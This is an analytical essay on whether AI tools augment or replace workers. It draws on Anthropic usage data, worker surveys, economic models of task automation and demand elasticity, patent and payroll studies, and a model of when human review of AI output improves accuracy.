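In Anthropic's chat figures for November 2025, automation was 45 per cent and directive conversations were 32 per cent, so feedback loops, the rest of automation, were about 13 per cent.

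| Data | Augmentation, with feedback loops | Augmentation, without feedback loops |
|---|---|---|
| Jadhav and Danve | 78.7% | 46.2% |
| Anthropic's chat app, November 2025 | About 65% | 52% |

The two rows aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reports shares of conversations, while Jadhav and Danve worked from patterns for 3,364 tasks and may have given rare tasks as much weight as common ones. They also say the Index found that augmentation outnumbers automation by roughly four to one, but the first edition's figures were 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation, or about 1.3 to one.

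The shop owner with the broken payment page shows why feedback loops are hard to classify. Jadhav and Danve could point out that the owner took part in every step, and Anthropic could reply that a few lines of code would have done the same job. Anthropic's grouping seems better here because the owner made hardly any of the decisions.

Anthropic's distinction between the groups has become less clear, though. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, and calls this a feedback loop. The example closely resembles Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration, in which a user asks for better metrics in a marketing plan. A user who asks for a casual tone is making a decision about the email, whereas software could have passed on an error message by itself. A classifier that looked for decisions in the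 user's messages would measure agency better than either grouping.

### The same model in two products

The June edition also measured how many decisions people left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people left more to the model in Claude Code than in the chat app and Cowork, a product that brings similar automation to people who don't program. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in the chat app and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human message.

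When the researchers looked only at sessions that used Claude Sonnet, people still gave the model 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code, so the more frequent use of Anthropic's most capable models there doesn't fully explain the gap. A product can therefore predict how much people delegate even when the class of model is the same. Unlike the students in the Turkish experiment, these people chose their product, and someone who already plans to hand over a job has good reason to open Claude Code. Grouping Cowork with the chat app may have hidden some of the difference, since Cowork can work alone for hours.

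### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't show what users do afterwards, so Handa and colleagues could not see whether people checked Claude's answers, rewrote them or copied them without reading. They also couldn't tell whether someone who asked about nutrition was a dietitian or a person planning dinner. If two accountants asked for the same spreadsheet formula, their logs might look identical even if one could have written it unaided and the other had lost that ability after a year of asking Claude.

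People who never use Claude don't appear in the logs. If a marketing manager has it translate a brochure, the logs contain nothing about the translator who used to get the job. They also leave out employers' decisions, such as whether to use the same drafted replies to help ten support workers answer customers faster or to manage with five.

Anthropic linked its records to a survey of about 9,700 users in spring 2026. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effects on their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that skills can erode even while people report learning. That caution is reasonable, since the Turkish students misjudged their own learning. The survey reached only fairly regular Claude users, about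 30 per cent of whom worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers.

### What workers want

Surveys can at least show which tasks people would like to hand over. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers viewed automation favourably for 46 per cent of the tasks, even after thinking about possible job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

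The researchers also asked how much human involvement each task should have. Their five-level scale ran from the AI doing the task alone, through equal partnership, to the task depending on continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. These preferences concern tasks rather than kinds of AI. An office manager might want a model to process invoices alone but only comment on a letter to an important client.

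Even a tool that leaves someone's job intact could take over the part they like best. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The tasks AI was most likely to affect, judging by patents, were disproportionately ones workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. Less vulnerable tasks tended to involve relationships and personal contact.

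Ranjit and colleagues then asked the workers what an AI system for these tasks should be like, and asked 197 developers what they would aim for. Developers emphasised polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual. Workers often experienced the developers' preferred traits as friction or rigidity, which suggests that good intentions aren't enough to make a tool helpful. But most of these developers were software, data and IT specialists recruited online, so the study doesn't show what the teams behind the leading assistants intend.

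### What a product's name predicts

Product names suggest different amounts of human involvement. A "copilot" implies that a person is in control, and an "assistant" implies that a person gives it instructions. An "agent" acts on a person's behalf, while an "AI employee" sounds like a substitute for a new hire. But vendors have no shared standard for these words.

GitHub, a software platform owned by Microsoft, launched Copilot in 2021 as a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. In May 2025 it added a Copilot coding agent. A programmer can assign this agent a task, let it work in the background and review the result later. The name "Copilot" now covers several of the levels of autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues distinguish, from suggesting the next line to planning and carrying out a whole change.

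Labels can also exaggerate how much a product replaces people. In 2024 the start-up Artisan advertised its AI sales software on San Francisco billboards with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive later said that he didn't really want people to stop, and that the company was hiring. The slogan drew attention but gave buyers little idea of how much supervision the software would need.

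The way a vendor charges may be more informative. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has sold its AI in two forms. A copilot for support staff costs a monthly fee per user, while an agent that answers customers directly costs 99 cents for each query it resolves. If a customer lays off half its support staff, Intercom loses copilot fees but may earn more from the agent. Here the label, the design and the price all distinguish the product that assists staff from the one that answers customers itself. Prices don't always separate different uses, though. Anthropic's paid subscriptions cover both the chat app and Claude Code, which people use quite differently.

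Company statements are vaguer than product names. In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people". OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and defines such intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two aims could be compatible, since a person with access to such a system might start a business that would once have needed 50 staff. But Altman's phrase leaves open whether employers would still need the people whom the tools elevate if machines could do most paid jobs better.

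Critics use the term "augmentation-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for describing labour-replacing products as tools that augment workers. A hopeful slogan alone is weak evidence of this, because the same model can serve both purposes and a company may sincerely prefer one of them. The evidence would be stronger if a vendor promised workers that a product would help them and then sold it to their employer by calculating the salaries it would save.

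Researchers could test whether product labels reflect real differences by collecting a few hundred products and recording how each is marketed, which steps need a person's approval, what the price depends on and how much users delegate. No such study seems to exist yet. Until one does, a buyer who wants to keep people involved would do better to ignore the label and ask what the software can do without approval.

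### How employers arrange the work

Even a product with a clear label and sensible defaults can have different effects in different workplaces. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, imagines two manufacturers that spend about the same amount on the same AI for quality control, scheduling and customer service. At one firm, the AI's recommendations go to supervisors, who decide what to do and instruct the workers. At the other, workers see the recommendations with explanations and can act on or overrule them. Managers at this second firm review the division of work every quarter, and workers' feedback improves the system. In the example, the second firm has higher productivity and loses fewer staff.

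Espinal Maya expresses the idea as a formula:

gain from AI = φ₀(D) × g(W, H)

*D* is the amount of AI a firm uses, *H* is the part of its workers' skill that AI can amplify, and *W* is the workplace's design, including who has the authority to decide. The same *D* can therefore produce very different gains, depending on *H* and *W*. In the model, giving workers more authority is the most profitable choice once *H* makes up a large enough share of the workforce's mental skills. Firms below that level can get stuck in what Espinal Maya calls an automation trap. They see little return from redesigning work around people, so they don't do it, and their workers never develop the skills that would make it worthwhile.

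The evidence for the model is thin. The two firms are an illustration, although the paper presents them as typical of recent findings. One such finding is that generative AI raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices, but that compares workers with different amounts of experience, not differently organised workplaces. Espinal Maya also reports that well-managed Colombian manufacturers tended to innovate more, but the survey covered 2019 and 2020, before today's chat models existed. Only 14 of the 120 papers he reviewed dealt with who has authority over decisions. It's plausible that the allocation of authority matters a great deal, but few people have measured it.

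The workshop whitepaper *When Does AI Augment Work?* offers a more practical way to examine a workplace, with six conditions that a redesigned workflow should meet before anyone calls it augmentation.

| Condition | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Lasting net value | The time saved reappears elsewhere as checking and repairs |
| Meaningful human control | Approval becomes a ceremony |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Nobody is responsible for an error, or an outage stops the work |
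| Deepening learning | Workers come to depend on the AI's output |
| Career pathways | Junior roles disappear |
| Job purpose | The AI gets the desirable tasks and people get the rest |

A firm can check value, control and accountability when it introduces a system, but effects on learning, careers and purpose may take years to appear. The conditions also depend on each other. Routine tasks with easily checked results are usually the safest to delegate, but juniors learn to recognise bad results by doing those tasks. If a firm delegates all of them, it may have nobody in ten years who can properly carry out approval procedures that work today.

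The whitepaper gives the example of a social survey in which an AI interviewer rewords questions, asks follow-ups and makes a first pass through the answers. Researchers decide what the survey is for, write the initial questions and interpret the results. They also draw up the first coding scheme themselves, partly because seeing the AI's version first could bias them and partly because junior researchers learn from doing it. The work is somewhat slower this way so that people stay able to judge the result.

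Few organisations collect the information needed to apply all six conditions. In Singapore, which the whitepaper uses as a test case, 28.5 per cent of firms said they had adopted AI. Of these, 70.7 per cent reported higher productivity, 18.9 per cent had redesigned roles and 6.2 per cent had reduced headcount. But the figures don't include the full cost of checking and correcting the AI's work, so it is uncertain whether even the first condition is met. The whitepaper also gives no rule for weighing one condition against another, for instance when a hospital system catches more tumours but removes a training post.

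In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow calls a person whom a machine assists a centaur, and a person who serves as the machine's assistant a reverse centaur. One of his examples is a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day. A hospital could buy software that offers a second opinion and let the radiologist look again whenever the two disagree, even if that means reading only 98. Or it could dismiss most of its radiologists and have the rest approve the software's diagnoses at high speed and take the blame for any tumour it misses. The hospital could buy the same software in either case and truthfully say that a human makes the final decision.

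Many employers are now making such choices. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic has gone further than most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started building tools to monitor the agents. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the delays in the company's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

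An employee who decides which agents to start and can wait until the next day to answer their questions is still a centaur in Doctorow's sense. An employee who spends the day working through a queue of approvals while a manager tracks delays is much closer to the radiologist in the second hospital.

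## Does the technology decide whether workers are helped or replaced?

The technology only partly determines whether workers are helped or replaced. A tool's design affects which tasks people keep and how much skill those tasks need. But the number of jobs also depends on how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper, which engineers can't design into a tool. The same invention often helps one occupation while replacing another.

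### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine could do. In this task model, the terms automation and augmentation apply to single tasks instead of whole jobs. A bookkeeper, for example, might enter invoices, chase late payments and advise the owner about tax. If software enters the invoices, the bookkeeper loses one task and has more time for the other two.

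In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) used the distinction between automation and augmentation to criticise the direction of AI research. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that the more closely machines imitate people, the more easily employers can replace people with them. Workers then lose economic and political bargaining power and depend on whoever controls the machines. They are trapped because they no longer have the power to force a change. Machines that do what people can't would leave workers indispensable and able to insist on a share of the gains.

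Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less value. If the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Researchers still pursue imitation because an existing human skill gives them a clear target they know is achievable, and managers pursue it because they find it easier to swap a machine into one task than to redesign a business.

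### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) replaces the simple contrast between automation and augmentation with five categories. It calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise pays well only if someone needs it and few people have it. American school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

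| Category | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers faster at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Takes over a task | Cable-installing robot | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Ambiguous |
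| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Yes |

Much of what people call augmentation falls into the first row, where workers could gain or lose. An electrician with a better cable stripper wires more buildings in a week, but if the price of wiring falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. Which task a machine takes over also matters. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that could do the storytelling they are paid for.

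Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much design matters.

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator directs a worker through a headset with cameras and sensors. It promises that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics.
- The AMT Assistant (the initials stand for aviation maintenance technician) works with a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs, readings and notes. It suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and sets realistic practice cases.
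- AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any established workers to undercut.

The first tool automates the mechanics' expertise, the second extends it and the third gives them new expertise. But a general model that could run the Assistant could probably run the Automator too, since both have to identify a fault and the right repair. The two tools differ mainly in the product built around the model and in who the airline hires to use it.

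Acemoglu and colleagues, who are among the best-known advocates of steering AI towards workers, concede that most real technologies combine several categories. Their Assistant, for instance, also lets novices do work that airlines used to reserve for experienced mechanics, who may not welcome the competition. They compare Empowerment Companion, which guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results by camera, with Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They call only the first potentially pro-worker, yet guess that the two use much the same technology and that the difference lies in "intention rather than technology". Later they write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use what exists.

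### One person's automation, another's opening

In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that a single tool can automate one person's work and augment another's. London taxi drivers typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and drivers' wages fell. But the same maps let millions of people drive for money without memorising the streets. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drove for Uber. An AI that diagnoses illness might reduce the value of doctors' training while letting nurses and paramedics do more.

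Their model has two tasks, one that needs a rare skill and one that almost anyone can do, and each unit of output requires both. Suppose 100 of 300 workers have the rare skill, and each of the 300 works two hours. A unit sells for $100. A skilled worker spends an hour on each task, makes one unit and earns up to $100. The others can't do the skilled task well enough to be worth hiring, so they work for themselves and earn $80.

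Then an AI takes over the skilled task. Anybody can now spend both hours on the easy task and make two units, minus perhaps 20 per cent because no one person does the whole job. The remaining 1.6 units are worth $160. If the AI costs 45 per cent of this, $88 is left to pay the worker. The 200 unskilled workers gain up to $8 each, the 100 skilled workers lose up to $12 each, and the industry employs 300 people instead of 100. If everyone had been skilled at the start, as in Acemoglu's earlier version of the model, adopting the same AI would only have lowered pay.

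Agrawal and colleagues add that technologies people regard as augmenting have sometimes increased inequality. Computers and the internet did things no human could do, but they helped educated workers most and displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. The economists therefore think developers should automate rare, highly paid skills so more people can benefit from them. They acknowledge that their examples show only that this can happen, and that AI's owners might keep most of the gains.

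Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that their Automator would open aircraft maintenance to people who would otherwise have worse-paid jobs. They also report that employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while the drivers' earnings fell relative to everyone else's. But these openings last only while the easy task still needs a person, and driverless taxis are now automating the driving as well.

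The objection does show that a single label can't describe a tool with both winners and losers, but designers could still influence who wins. The Automator would help newcomers at the expense of trained mechanics, while the Assistant would help both to some extent.

### Spreading expertise and keeping it scarce

In a 2026 response to Acemoglu and colleagues, Joshua Gans, who co-developed the two-task model, sees a contradiction in their definition. Expertise earns a premium because few people have it, so a tool that gives it to more people usually makes it less valuable. He compares this to schooling. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and universal education took away their advantage. Under the five categories, schooling would be an expertise-levelling technology with ambiguous effects on workers, but Gans says he has never heard anyone claim that universal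 education was bad for them.

Expertise can spread and stay valuable if demand for it grows quickly enough. The job title "data scientist" dates from about 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous, but they don't oppose them and say the tools have many benefits. Still, Gans's objection shows how narrow their unambiguous category is. Only a tool like Liftoff, which leads workers into a field with almost no incumbents, expands ability without creating competition for somebody, and the three economists themselves call it an unusual case.

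Gans would rather start by identifying the market failure. Economists object to fossil fuels because polluters don't pay for the damage, and he wants to know what the equivalent is for AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest one. Workers whose knowledge is essential to a successful product can often negotiate higher pay than they would get elsewhere, so managers gain from making them replaceable, even if the replacement is less productive. Suppose a product brings in $1 million, of which workers receive $400,000 and shareholders $600,000. If automating reduced revenue to $900,000 but cut workers' pay to $100,000, shareholders would receive $800,000, so the firm would automate.

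Brynjolfsson suggests another market failure. When people lose their jobs, part of the cost falls on their families and towns rather than on the employer. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how large the bias towards automation is. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist and that their own evidence is anecdotal.

### How demand changes the result

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on labour depends on the economy rather than on the AI itself. Fertiliser, for example, makes farms more productive without taking over any farm worker's task. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

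Tadepalli's example of the reverse is the bank teller. In his account, cash machines imitated tellers and took over one of their main tasks, yet teller employment benefited because the machines increased demand for bank branches. Teller employment fell after the iPhone, which didn't imitate any worker, made mobile banking possible and customers stopped needing branches.

A short calculation shows why demand matters so much. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose a new technology halves the labour needed for each unit of a product, the price also halves, and *e* stays constant. Sales are then 2^e times as high as before, and each unit takes half as much work:

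employment after ÷ employment before = ½ × 2^e = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Jobs for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Up 23% | 62 |
| 1 | Doubled | 100 |
| 2 | Four times as high | 200 |

If a technology doubles workers' productivity and the price elasticity of demand is 0.3, as it might be for a staple food, employment falls by about 38 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, employment doubles. The formula doesn't include the type of technology, so a machine that does half the tasks has the same effect on the number of jobs as a tool that makes people twice as fast. Brynjolfsson's own example of helpful technology is the jet engine, which made pilots far more productive and still led to more pilots because people flew so much more. If the elasticity of demand for flights had been 0.3, the jet engine would have put many pilots out of work.

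But the calculation optimistically assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a product's cost and the AI itself is free. Halving the labour then cuts the cost by only 30 per cent, and the number of jobs stays the same only if the elasticity is about 1.9. If AI removes 99 per cent of the labour, the cost falls by 59 per cent, and keeping the same number of jobs would take an elasticity of about 5.1. When no human work remains, extra sales create no jobs in that task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise says that growth requires customers to respond strongly to lower prices and human skill to remain hard to replace. The first condition is economic, but the second depends heavily on the technology.

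*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) tests the role of demand in a simulated labour market where firms can hire AI workers as well as people. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. With elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms expanded enough to take on AI while dismissing fewer people. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case. The simple formula predicts job growth at an elasticity of 1.5, but unemployment rose sharply in the simulation, probably because AI workers can also fill the new positions that growth creates.

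Tadepalli's examples are weaker than his general point. Fertiliser makes existing workers more productive, and Acemoglu and colleagues already class such technologies as ambiguous. Tadepalli says the iPhone certainly meets their definition of a pro-worker technology, but banking apps that let customers deposit cheques and transfer money have automated much of what tellers did.

His third example is More Like This, a search tool that American patent examiners use to find earlier inventions. Examiners used to spend up to a day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided it lets examiners make deeper comparisons and doesn't just speed up the old ones. Tadepalli reads them as saying that whether the tool is pro-worker depends on whether the patent office hires fewer examiners. They don't quite say that, but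 the office's managers will decide how examiners spend the time they save, and nobody could learn that decision by inspecting the software. So he has good reason to doubt that a funder could certify the tool as pro-worker in advance, as some of the trio's nine policy proposals seem to require.

Still, an effect can depend on both the economy and the technology. In the same economy, with the same demand for flights, mechanics would be better paid with the Assistant than with the Automator, because airlines using the Assistant would still need mechanics' knowledge. Tadepalli's argument works better for the number of jobs than for the kind of work that remains.

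The think tank ITIF, in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), rejects the goal of protecting existing work. It argues that tractors made society richer because farms needed fewer people, and that many jobs are so dull or painful that workers would be better off without them. It cites official figures showing that about 66 per cent of Americans who had lost a long-held job were working again when surveyed. The argument about tractors is persuasive over a century. But about a third of those people weren't working, and the figures cover job losses of every kind, at a time when machines could do much less than they may soon do.

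### What patents predict

The distinction between automation and augmentation is useful if it predicts something about jobs. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues tested it on American patents issued between 1920 and 2018. They used software to compare the text of each patent with two descriptions of every occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform, taken from official dictionaries of occupations, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces, as shown by the job titles in census records. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail processor matched the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the job title "Technician, fingernail".

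A patent could count as augmenting, automating, both or neither, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Occupations with many augmenting patents also tended to have many automating ones, with a correlation of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018. One patent for storing confidential information augmented computer scientists and automated the work of billing clerks. So Autor and colleagues measured the relationship between an invention and an occupation rather than sorting inventions into two kinds.

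That relationship did predict employment. To separate cause from coincidence, the researchers looked at increases in patenting that followed breakthrough inventions two decades earlier. An occupation with 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation gained about 0.36 per cent in employment over a decade, while one with 10 per cent more exposure to automation lost about 0.42 per cent. Only the augmenting patents led to new job titles. Because the two kinds of exposure are highly correlated, occupations often have more of both, and the two effects would almost cancel out in an occupation with 10 per cent more of each.

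The researchers did find some differences between broad fields. Patents for instruments and information technology were the most augmenting on average, while those for engineering, construction and mining were the most automating. A funder could therefore have favoured augmentation somewhat by choosing between fields. But the patents end in 2018, before today's general models, and one such model can be used in nearly every occupation.

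### What has happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used the payroll records of several million Americans and found no widespread job losses from AI up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, while it had grown by about 10 per cent in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

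Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the type of use mattered, using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. They ranked occupations by automation, augmentation and how much people used Claude for the occupation's tasks, then analysed all three measures together. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in automation. This link weakened steadily with age. More augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40, by about 2.4 points for those aged 41 to 49.

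This age pattern fits the task model. Newcomers rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which general models have plenty of, and employers often hire them for the checkable tasks that are easiest to hand over. Experienced workers have more knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers argue that changes in interest rates are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring.

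But the researchers call their findings descriptive, and there are good reasons for caution. The gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was about 18 percentage points. It shrank to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, and to a statistically insignificant 8 after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. Some differences between exposed and unexposed occupations also appeared before ChatGPT. Anthropic's labels have weaknesses too, such as their disputed treatment of feedback loops.

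*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) gives less support to the distinction between automation and augmentation. It found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising before ChatGPT's launch, and that ranking occupations by automation or by augmentation gave similar results. Occupations that use AI a lot tend to score high on both, so looking at one measure at a time could hide a difference that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found by analysing them together. The 2026 paper also measures unemployment risk, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure employment in each age group. Greater exposure doesn't always go with lower employment, either. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, cites a study of South Korea in which employment was higher where exposure to AI was higher.

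The distinction between helping and replacing workers has some predictive value, more clearly for patents than for chat logs. In the patent study, it describes how an invention relates to an occupation, and in the payroll study, it describes how people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. Neither study found two separate groups of technologies, one that helps workers and one that replaces them.

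### Pay and decisions

Employment and wages are also incomplete measures of agency. Suppose a strong union kept mechanics' pay at $79,000 after an airline introduced the Automator. The mechanics would lose no money, but they would spend the day following instructions from a headset. Some workers gain agency without becoming scarcer. Delivery couriers in China have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a delivery platform added a chatbot that turns speech into text and back, and customers' reviews of these couriers became as good as those of other couriers. The couriers can now do the whole job themselves, although this makes them stronger competition for other couriers.

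The five categories don't cover who makes the decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues raise this issue separately when they object that Amazon's Flex app reduces drivers' autonomy. Their objection would apply even if the drivers were well paid.

In *Can machines replace human workers?* (2026), Enrique Fernandez Macias, a researcher at the European Commission, divides work into an operational part, which carries out specified steps, and an agentic part, which interprets situations, exercises judgement and adapts. He argues that machines can replace only the operational part, so whether an employer can automate a job depends on how the employer has organised it. His historical example is Taylorism, the management method that moved decisions from workers to managers and reduced jobs to fixed steps. In his account, employers typically removed the judgement from a job before they automated it.

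Fernandez Macias's claim that AI can't replace the agentic part is hard to accept as it stands. AI agents already interpret error messages, choose what to try next and change their plans when something fails. He calls this simulated agency, since a system with real agency could refuse and resist as human workers can. But an employer who wants a broken payment page fixed needs good decisions from any source, and may prefer a worker that doesn't resist. His argument is more convincing about power. He describes a possible economy in which a few people make the decisions, machines carry them out, and everyone else could have a comfortable income but almost no say.

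If he is right about the order of events, workers' loss of discretion may also be an early warning that they will be replaced. When a mechanic follows a headset all day, each repair is already a sequence of instructions, which the imagined developers of the Automator plan to give to a robot.

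## Does an empowering tool stay empowering as models improve?

An empowering tool can turn into a replacing one without anybody changing its design. When a model makes many mistakes, a person who checks its answers improves them, so an employer has reason to keep that person. Once the model is accurate enough, checking can make its answers worse. People may still want to decide for themselves, but they will need reasons other than accuracy.

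### When a reviewer helps

Suppose a model assesses insurance claims and a clerk checks every assessment. The model is right with probability *p*. The clerk corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share *f* of its right answers by overruling them. The clerk changes the accuracy of the final decisions by:

gain = (1 − p) × c − p × f

The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims if the clerk corrects half the model's errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right answers.

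| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after the check | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 | 35 | 81.5% | +0.115 |
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% | +0.060 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | +0.005 |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% | −0.039 |

The clerk is just as good in the last row as in the first. The gain falls to zero when *p* = *c* / (*c* + *f*), about 91 per cent here. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time, a clerk who still catches half the errors must spoil fewer than one right answer in 98 to be of any use.

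In practice, *c* and *f* change as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI in high-stakes fields, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so *c* probably falls as models improve. People might also learn to overrule a good model less often, which would lower *f*, but a clerk who never overrules the model adds to costs without improving the results.

One experiment comes close to the bottom of the table. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right 76 per cent of the time, 14 points less than the model, so they must have overturned at least 16 per cent of its correct judgments.

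One remedy is to send people only the cases where the model is unsure. Suppose the 98 per cent accurate model flags 50 of the 1,000 claims, including 15 of its 20 errors. The clerk, with the same *c* and *f*, corrects seven or eight errors and spoils about two right answers, so accuracy rises to nearly 98.6 per cent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of arrangement at Google DeepMind on fact-checking AI-written text. Combining the AI's ratings with people's, based on the AI's confidence, worked better than relying on either alone.

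The information people see before they decide also matters. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong, where a reviewer is most needed.

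Even when this remedy works, it keeps the clerk useful by shrinking the clerk's job. The clerk now sees only the 5 per cent of claims that the model selects.

### Human-AI teams in experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems.

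One of the experiments kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, which makes the role of human skill unusually clear.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With AI accuracy (*p*) at 0.73 in both tasks, human checking lowered accuracy by 4 points in the hotel-review task and raised it by 17 in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. So experts can keep improving results at higher levels of AI accuracy than novices can, and there is no single level at which human review becomes harmful.

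The same three researchers now run *AutoAnalysis*, whose October 2026 update covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that teams are getting worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The project accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, so most of the models in it are probably older than the ones people use now.

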